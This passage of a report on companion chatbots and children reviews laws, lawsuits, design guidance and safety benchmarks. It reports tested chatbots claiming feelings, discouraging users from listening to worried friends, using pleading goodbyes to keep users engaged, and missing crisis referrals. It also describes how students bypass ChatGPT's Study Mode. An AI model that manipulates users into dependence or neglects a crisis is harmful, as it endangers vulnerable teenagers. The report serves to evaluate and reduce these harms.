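| New York's companion law | Passed in 2025 | Reasonable efforts to detect and address suicidal thoughts or self-harm | Crisis response |
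| California's SB 243 | In force | Disclosure, three-hour break reminders for known minors, crisis protocol, limits on sexual material for known minors | Disclosure and crisis response |
| California's SB 1119 | Signed in September 2026, main duties from July 2027 | Age checks, time limits, memory and notification defaults, limits on emotional claims and flattery | Design and access |
| KIDS Act, federal bill | Through the House but not law by August 2026 | Disclosure, crisis resources, three-hour break reminders for minors | Disclosure, in its chatbot rules |
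| GUARD Act, federal bill | Introduced | Age verification, ban on AI companions for minors | Access |

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* describes SB 243 as the first of these laws with protections tailored to minors. Several states, including Colorado, Oregon and Washington, have since used it as a model. Most of their proposals would require regular disclosure and crisis referrals, and many would also limit manipulative design or unpredictable rewards for minors. JCOTS criticises vague terms such as "reasonable efforts" and the long lists of exempt products. It also doubts that state attorneys general, who usually enforce these laws, have enough staff.

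SB 1119 regulates design in much more detail. Companies will have to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from telling a child that it has emotions, that it understands them because of a special relationship, or that they should rely on it for emotional support. It must not flatter a child excessively, discourage breaks, or present a purchase as necessary to keep the relationship going. "But I care", from the relational transcript in Kim and colleagues' experiment, would probably break the rule against claiming emotions, and "Please don't leave, I need you!" would break at least two rules. It is less clear whether a mild "You're leaving already?" discourages a child from taking a break, and a court may have to decide.

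SB 1119 seems to leave a six-month gap in California's specific protections for minors. It deletes SB 243's duties towards known minors, including the break reminders and the rule on sexual material, and doesn't delay the deletion. Ordinary Californian laws take effect on 1 January, but the main replacement duties start on 1 July 2027. Until then, minors would apparently have only the protections that SB 243 gives to everybody, unless companies keep the old measures voluntarily.

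California can impose penalties of up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one, and children who suffer actual harm can sue. Independent auditors must check companies' safeguards from 2029, but companies with annual revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032. That exemption probably covers many specialised companion apps. The full audit reports will stay confidential, and only summaries will be published.

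No federal chatbot law had passed by August 2026. One bill, the SAFE BOTs Act, would require companies to tell minors that a chatbot is not human, remind them to take a break after three hours, and have policies on sexual material, drugs, alcohol and gambling. It would order a four-year study of the risks and benefits of chatbots for minors' mental health, which could help fill a large evidence gap. The bill would also block state laws on the same subjects. A White House executive order discourages burdensome state AI laws but exempts child safety, which partly explains why states have focused on minors.

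The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies to make clear that people are dealing with an AI unless this is obvious. It also bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age and distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. A companion chatbot that sends pleading messages when a child tries to leave might fall under that ban, but a regulator would have to establish how harmful the messages were.

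### Investigations and lawsuits

In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies to explain how they assess and limit the risks of companion chatbots for children and teenagers. The companies included OpenAI, Character.AI, Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet. The agency was gathering information and had not found that any of them had broken the law.

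States have also sued under existing laws, and their claims remain allegations. The case most relevant to emotional dependence is Kentucky's. The state sued Character.AI in January 2026, alleging that the company used deceptive and addictive design to hook minors. In May, Pennsylvania sued Character.AI over a character called Emilie that presented itself as a doctor of psychiatry. In June, Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that the company's promotion misled ordinary consumers into thinking ChatGPT had clinical expertise.

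The Florida and Pennsylvania cases depend largely on what a chatbot or its maker claimed, which a court can check against adverts and transcripts. Kentucky has the harder task because it needs evidence of how the design affected children. Companies hold most of that evidence, such as records of how long minors stay after each kind of reply. JCOTS notes that much of what the public knows about social media companies' safety records came from whistleblowers, journalists and court cases.

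## Design guidance and tests of chatbot behaviour

It is unclear whether a chatbot that tells a child "I'm really sorry, that hurts" would break SB 1119's rule against claiming emotions. Companies therefore need more detailed advice on how chatbots should talk to teenagers, and regulators need a way to check whether chatbots follow it. Experts largely agree on how chatbots should handle romance and crises but disagree about whether minors should have companion chatbots at all. Most tests so far use adults or computer programs posing as young people.

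### Two replies about a jealous friend

Neugnot-Cerioli wrote *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* for iRAISE, an international coalition led by the Paris Peace Forum and everyone.AI. Staff at AI companies first told the project team which decisions about young users they found hardest, such as how human a chatbot should seem and when it should give a direct answer. The team then consulted experts on child development, mental health and children's rights. At a two-day workshop, company staff, child-safety groups and academics wrote and compared replies to imaginary teenagers.

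The resulting framework sorts a chatbot's behaviour into three types of cue. Anthropomorphic cues, such as "I'm sad", suggest that the chatbot has an inner life or a body. Interactional cues concern how it handles the conversation, for example whether it flatters the user, simply agrees or helps them think. Relational cues present it as part of the user's social life, for example as a loyal friend. Raters would grade each behaviour from low to high intensity, because a reply can become riskier without containing anything a content filter would block.

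In one workshop exercise, a teenager has had a fight with a best friend who gets jealous when the teenager talks to other people. The groups compared two replies.

| Part of the reply | Low intensity | High intensity |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | Goes straight to the advice | "I'm really sorry, that hurts." |
| Backstory | None | "I went through jealousy in friendships at your age" |
| Attachment | None | "I'm here with you." |
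| Advice about the friend | Talk when calm, explain the pressure, set a boundary if it continues | The same |
| Next step | Talk to a trusted adult if stuck | "Tell me what she said next and we'll plan what you send." |

The groups consistently judged the high-intensity reply riskier, although its advice was sound. Neugnot-Cerioli describes both replies as pointing towards trusted support, but only the low-intensity reply mentions an adult. The high-intensity reply instead invites the teenager back to the chatbot, which may matter more than the chatbot's invented childhood. A cleaner comparison would mention the adult in both replies and add the invented childhood to only one. Kim and colleagues also changed several things at once in their experiment on tone, so neither comparison can show which phrases do the most to create closeness.

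Workshop participants wrote the replies themselves, imagining they were chatbots with stronger or weaker safeguards. The levels of intensity they tried may not match those of real products, as Neugnot-Cerioli acknowledges.

A company can't yet use the framework to score its own chatbot because the synthesis doesn't include the full definitions or rating method. Those are planned for a later publication, the Emotional Reliance framework, which iRAISE does not appear to have released. The coalition's next study, announced in Paris Peace Forum's *Protecting Children in the Age of AI* (2026), instead maps the likely benefits and risks of generative AI for children from birth to 17.

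### What the experts agreed on

The workshop agreed on seven limits for chatbots that talk to under-18s. A chatbot should not:

- present itself as a romantic or sexual partner, even in role-play
- encourage over-reliance or suggest that only it understands the user
- leave any doubt that it isn't human
- agree so readily that the user gets no honest feedback
- make bold judgements when it knows little about the situation
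- respond to a disclosure such as self-harm without directing the user to human help
- use language or features that discourage leaving

The experts could not agree on how much empathy a chatbot should express, since warmth might help a teenager seek support or make them more dependent. They also left open whether a chatbot may say "I want to help", whether a fictional character may claim to feel cold or pain, and how protections should change with age.

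These limits are based on expert judgement, not on studies of teenagers' outcomes. De Freitas and colleagues' experiments with adults support the last limit, because manipulative goodbyes kept people chatting for longer. But nobody has tested whether adolescents are less dependent after a year if their chatbot never says "only I understand you".

The consensus is also not fully independent of the research, because Thao Ha, Pilyoung Kim and Ying Xu, whose studies of teenagers and children point in similar directions, contributed to the synthesis. Company staff also helped choose the limits, which probably made them more practical but gave the industry a say in its own restrictions.

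### Supervision and privacy

The American Psychological Association (APA) thinks young people might benefit from AI if they also get enough human contact. Its 2025 health advisory on AI and adolescents calls for healthy boundaries in simulated relationships. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) quotes the APA's chief executive, Arthur C. Evans Jr, who asks for stronger protection for younger users and says young people's experiences with AI should be "thoroughly supervised and discussed with trusted adults".

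Close supervision can conflict with a child's right to privacy. UNICEF, the UN children's agency, bases its AI guidance on the Convention on the Rights of the Child, which protects children's safety, privacy and right to be heard. Neugnot-Cerioli uses the same treaty and argues that teenagers should have more independence as their abilities develop. A parent can reasonably read everything a seven-year-old types to a chatbot, but a 16-year-old may stop confiding in it if a parent reads everything or receives alerts.

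The rights approach also restricts companies. A chatbot can infer that a user is insecure or quarrelling with their parents even if the user never says so directly. Neugnot-Cerioli recommends that companies collect and keep as little of this information as possible, and that they not measure an app's value by how much time a child spends on it.

### Better companions or none

Common Sense Media's *Social AI Companions* takes the strictest position, that nobody under 18 should use social AI companions. In its tests, companions claimed to be real, to have feelings, and to eat or sleep. When testers said their friends were worried about their heavy use, companions discouraged them from listening to those friends. The companions also supported plans to drop out of school or leave home without preparation.

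The organisation concludes that the risks far outweigh any benefits. Its tests are good evidence that those products were unsafe, but not that every possible companion would be. Its survey was less alarming than the tests. Although 31 percent of teenagers found conversations with companions at least as satisfying as those with friends, 80 percent of companion users spent more time with friends than with companions.

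The think tank ITIF opposes blanket bans because children would lose access to useful tools. It prefers parental controls and safeguards against documented harms. Ha's group likewise favours careful design over keeping teenagers away from AI. iRAISE's experts concluded that adolescents should have access to generative AI, but did not decide whether companions should follow the same rules as other chatbots.

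In practice, these positions are closer than they sound. A companion that followed all seven iRAISE limits could not act as a boyfriend, claim to miss the user or ask them to stay. Few companies would sell that as a companion. It would be more like a storytelling app, or a polite assistant that users can confide in.

A ban on companion apps would also leave teenagers free to confide in general-purpose chatbots. Common Sense Media therefore advises teenagers not to use these chatbots for emotional support either, unless companies change them significantly. But it accepts that design can make a difference. For *Some AI Mental Health Apps Are Actively Harmful for Teens* (2026), its researchers and Stanford psychiatrists conducted more than 3,100 exchanges with five AI therapy apps. They rated one app unacceptable but also described what a safer design would look like.

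The case for banning romantic companion chatbots is stronger than the case for banning all companion chatbots. iRAISE's experts set firm limits where the possible harm was high and the benefits were weak or available elsewhere. A 14-year-old can practise conversation without a simulated romantic partner, for example. Whether a ban is right for isolated teenagers is still an open question, because no trial has compared those who have a well-designed companion with those who don't.

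### OpenAI's rules for ChatGPT

The Model Spec is OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. In December 2025 the company added principles for users aged 13 to 17, with four commitments: to put safety first, encourage support from real people, treat teenagers neither as small children nor as adults, and be open about what to expect.

OpenAI tightened these rules in August 2026. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* quotes the new wording, under which the model should not suggest that it has personal feelings for a young user, imply that it has a body or claim to be conscious. It should also refuse first-person sexual or violent role-play, even if it isn't explicit. OpenAI adds in The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens and will auto-enrol under-18s* that the model shouldn't call itself a friend.

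These rules are fairly close to iRAISE's limits on romance and human-likeness, but OpenAI and iRAISE differ more on presentation. OpenAI invites teenagers to choose a colour and a voice that "matches your vibe", while iRAISE's experts count voice among the cues that make a chatbot seem human. OpenAI argues that such choices make the product feel personal without blurring the line between a tool and a relationship. That may be true of an accent colour, but it is less certain for a voice that a teenager hears regularly.

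The principles describe how OpenAI intends its models to behave, but the models do not always follow them. The company has begun to publish results of tests for under-18s in its system cards, the reports that accompany new models. It lists self-harm, eating disorders, violence, age-restricted goods and sexual content as test areas, but not emotional dependence, although the rules tell ChatGPT not to encourage it. Parents and regulators have to rely mainly on outside tests to learn whether ChatGPT follows that rule.

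### Measuring how human a chatbot acts

Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, built an automatic test for human-like behaviour in chatbots at Google DeepMind. One language model plays a user and starts a five-turn conversation with the chatbot in one of eight scenarios. The researchers repeat this hundreds of times for each chatbot. Three other models then check the chatbot's messages for behaviours such as claiming feelings or building a relationship, and the test simply counts words like "I" and "me".

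Most of these behaviours first appeared only after several turns, so a test based on the first reply would have missed them. To check the scores against people's perceptions, the researchers also had 1,101 participants talk to either a very human-like version of a chatbot or a much less human-like one. The scores matched how human the chatbot seemed to them. The four models tested date from 2024, so the method is now more useful than the scores.

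The test counts human-like behaviour without judging whether it is appropriate. *INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) comes closer to measuring what iRAISE's experts worry about. This benchmark, a standard set of test questions, has 368 prompts based on 31 behaviours seen in people who bond with AI. It classes each chatbot reply as reinforcing companionship, maintaining a boundary or being neutral. If a user writes that nobody else listens, "I'll always be here for you" would reinforce companionship, while asking which relative they might call would maintain a boundary.

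All four models in the study (Gemma-3, Phi-4, o3-mini and Claude-4) reinforced companionship much more often than they set boundaries, though the gap varied by model. A perfect score would not necessarily be desirable, because a chatbot could set a boundary in every reply without offering any comfort. Kaffee and colleagues say that users need both emotional support and appropriate boundaries.

*Beyond Small Talk* (2026) applies INTIMA to conversations in which a simulated user gradually reveals more. Three models rate each reply as low, medium or high on ten behaviours, including flattery, isolating the user and trying to keep them talking. The three models each gave a different rating in about 1.6 percent of cases, compared with the 22 percent expected from random ratings.

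But models can agree with each other and still be wrong. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) compared a model's ratings with experts' ratings in scenarios about adolescent mental health, and the two matched exactly on 77 percent of 30 items. With so few items, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 60 to 88 percent. A difference of a few points between two chatbots may therefore reflect the model doing the rating more than the chatbots' behaviour.

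### Scores from 32 models

The broadest recent results come from KORA, a child-safety benchmark. Herlin's *We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety* reports that in spring 2026 KORA tested models from nine companies on 25 kinds of risk. One of these risks is parasocial attachment, which KORA defines as encouraging emotional dependence by posing as a sentient friend or partner, claiming feelings or starting a romance.

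| Result | Score |
|---|---|
| Parasocial attachment, all models | 27% |
| Handling of mental health, all models | 28% |
| Academic dishonesty, all models | 16% |
| Overall, median Anthropic model | 75% |
| Overall, median OpenAI model | 55% |
| Overall, median Mistral model | 13% |

Higher scores are better, so the average model did badly on the risks that matter most for companionship and homework. Companies have released newer models since, but these are not always safer than earlier ones. GPT-5.2 scored nearly 40 points higher than the older GPT-4o, but its successor, GPT-5.4, scored lower than GPT-5.2.

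The testers ran every test twice, the second time telling the model that it was talking to a child of a particular age. Every model improved, by 26 points on average. Much of the problem is therefore that models don't adjust to children unless told to, and a company could fix part of it with one line in the system prompt. But psychological and emotional safety improved by only 14 points.

Herlin also compared models' habits with their overall scores. How often a model suggested involving a parent, teacher or other trusted adult accounted for 77 percent of the variation in scores between models, while avoiding human-like behaviour accounted for 1 percent. The low figure doesn't show that acting human is harmless, because the overall score covers dangers as different as hate speech and illegal activity, most of which have little to do with attachment. The judge also probably counts suggesting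 an adult as part of a good answer, so some of the link between that habit and a high score may be built into the scoring.

### Posing as a teenager in crisis

Researchers can also pose as a teenager in serious trouble and see whether a chatbot directs them to help. Brewster and colleagues did this in 2025 with a range of consumer chatbots, using messages about adolescent health crises. Neugnot-Cerioli reports that the team found inconsistent safeguards and was particularly concerned about companion products.

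The largest recent test of this kind is Common Sense Media's assessment of ChatGPT for Teens, published in October 2026. The testers tried ChatGPT with teenage accounts in July and early August, then repeated the same prompts on the same kinds of accounts after OpenAI launched the teenage version on 18 August. They used more than 4,000 prompts in all.

ChatGPT still refused explicit sexual role-play, but after the launch it failed to refer users to crisis help in more than a quarter of the conversations that called for it. It scored below the testers' 95 percent pass mark on three of the five most severe harms, and it continued to talk like a friend when testers treated it as a person. According to Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026), which relays a report by TechCrunch, it had mostly stopped asking follow-up questions that keep users talking, but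 it still found other ways to invite them to stay, even during crises.

Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" and asked OpenAI to keep teenagers off the product until it is safe. An earlier assessment had rated it "High Risk" but credited it with real progress. OpenAI disputes the new findings and says the tests did not reflect how its safeguards for teenagers work. The institute that ran the tests discloses that its funders include makers of some of the products it evaluates.

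Using the same prompts before and after the launch is much more informative than testing once. But OpenAI may have altered the underlying model in the same weeks, so the teenage version may not have caused every difference. Testing adult accounts on the same dates would have helped to separate the two effects. The missed referrals are a serious failing whatever caused them.

A simple pass rate also treats all mistakes alike. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* proposes weighting each problem by how common it is among American teenagers and by its severity, scored as 0, 0.1, 0.4 or 1. Suppose a chatbot mishandles 15 percent of conversations about a problem with a severity score of 0.1, and 2 percent of those about an equally common problem with a score of 1. The weighted risks are 0.015 and 0.02, so the company should fix the rarer mistake first.

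Benchmarks for other groups are appearing too. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026) has 500 single questions and 100 simulated conversations for ages 7 to 11. In one, a child asks about a phrase they heard older pupils use. *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026) tested 13 models on situations written for Chinese teenagers, and even the best gave some harmful replies. The paper warns that a good score does not make a model suitable for adolescents to use unsupervised.

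### Does the tutor give the answer away?

KORA tests homework help by having a simulated child ask for it. Most models did the work for the child, but Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 73 percent on academic dishonesty, where higher is better, so the models' low average score is not due to a technical limit.

Oxford CCAI's *How an EMBER Machine looks like for Children* discusses a reply in which Haiku encouraged a child to think independently but also supplied text that the child could hand in. KORA penalises a model for giving a direct answer, and the paper raises the possibility that a more nuanced score would be fairer. This concern is reasonable because a pupil who has tried a problem three times may learn a lot from a full solution. In the NUMI trial, students who saw worked solutions remembered about as much a week later as those who had an AI tutor. A benchmark should therefore distinguish between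 an answer given before the first attempt and one given after several.

The test should also last long enough for a simulated student to act impatient. The student could ask for the answer, then claim that the teacher allows it, then say the work is due in five minutes, and then type "idk" three times. Testers could record when the chatbot gives the full solution and how many steps the student had contributed by then.

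Testers who examine only a tutoring chatbot's replies can miss easy ways for students to avoid the tutoring. Common Sense Media found that ChatGPT for Teens has a "Show me the answer" option that skips the tutoring in Study Mode. During study hours set by a parent, a student could also leave Study Mode by deleting the "@study" label from the message.

Testers need to try the finished app as well as the model behind it. KORA has started doing this with 11 apps, running 104 simulated conversations on each with default settings. A perfect result would show only that an app withholds answers, and withholding answers did not raise exam scores in the Turkish trial.

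### From one conversation to months of use

Common Sense Media's test of parental alerts shows that a short test can be misleading. Testers wrote openly about suicide, self-harm and disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and no parent received an alert. Alerts arrived only for accounts that had weeks of conversations on sensitive topics. The testers infer that alerts depend more on an account's history than on how serious a message is. If so, testing only new accounts would lead testers to conclude that the alerts never work, and they might miss the danger to a teenager who opens an account during a crisis if they tested only old ones.

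Small failure rates also add up over months. If a chatbot mishandles 5 percent of crisis conversations, which would just meet the 95 percent pass mark, the chance that a teenager who has *n* such conversations gets at least one bad response is

*1 − 0.95ⁿ*

For 20 conversations, that is about 64 percent. The formula assumes that failures are independent, which is unlikely. A chatbot that stores details about the user may repeat a mistake with one person and never make it with another, so the average rate can hide a few teenagers who repeatedly get bad responses.

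Some signs of dependence appear in what the user writes, whatever the chatbot replies. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) lists such signs, including saying that the chatbot has reduced the need to talk to other people, letting it decide what one's feelings mean, and becoming upset when it departs from its usual character. A company could count such statements in a user's messages over several months. A steady rise would be a reason to check on the user, but a single message expressing loneliness would not.

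Software might also intervene during a conversation. *Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* (2025) uses a language model to look for signs that a one-sided bond is forming. The researchers tried it on only thirty invented dialogues, enough to show that the idea is feasible but not how often it would wrongly interrupt a real teenager. Both approaches require analysing very private messages, which creates the same conflict between safety and privacy as parental supervision.

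Testers could learn more by keeping the same simulated teenager on an app for three months, with memory switched on, and repeating the tests after each update. This would show whether the chatbot becomes more affectionate or stops suggesting that the user talk to other people, but not whether real teenagers sleep less or see fewer friends. A chatbot could pass every test even if someone used it for three hours a night. To study these effects, researchers need records of real use, collected with the teenagers' consent, and repeated measures of their wellbeing. Herlin asks companies to share anonymised usage data for this purpose.
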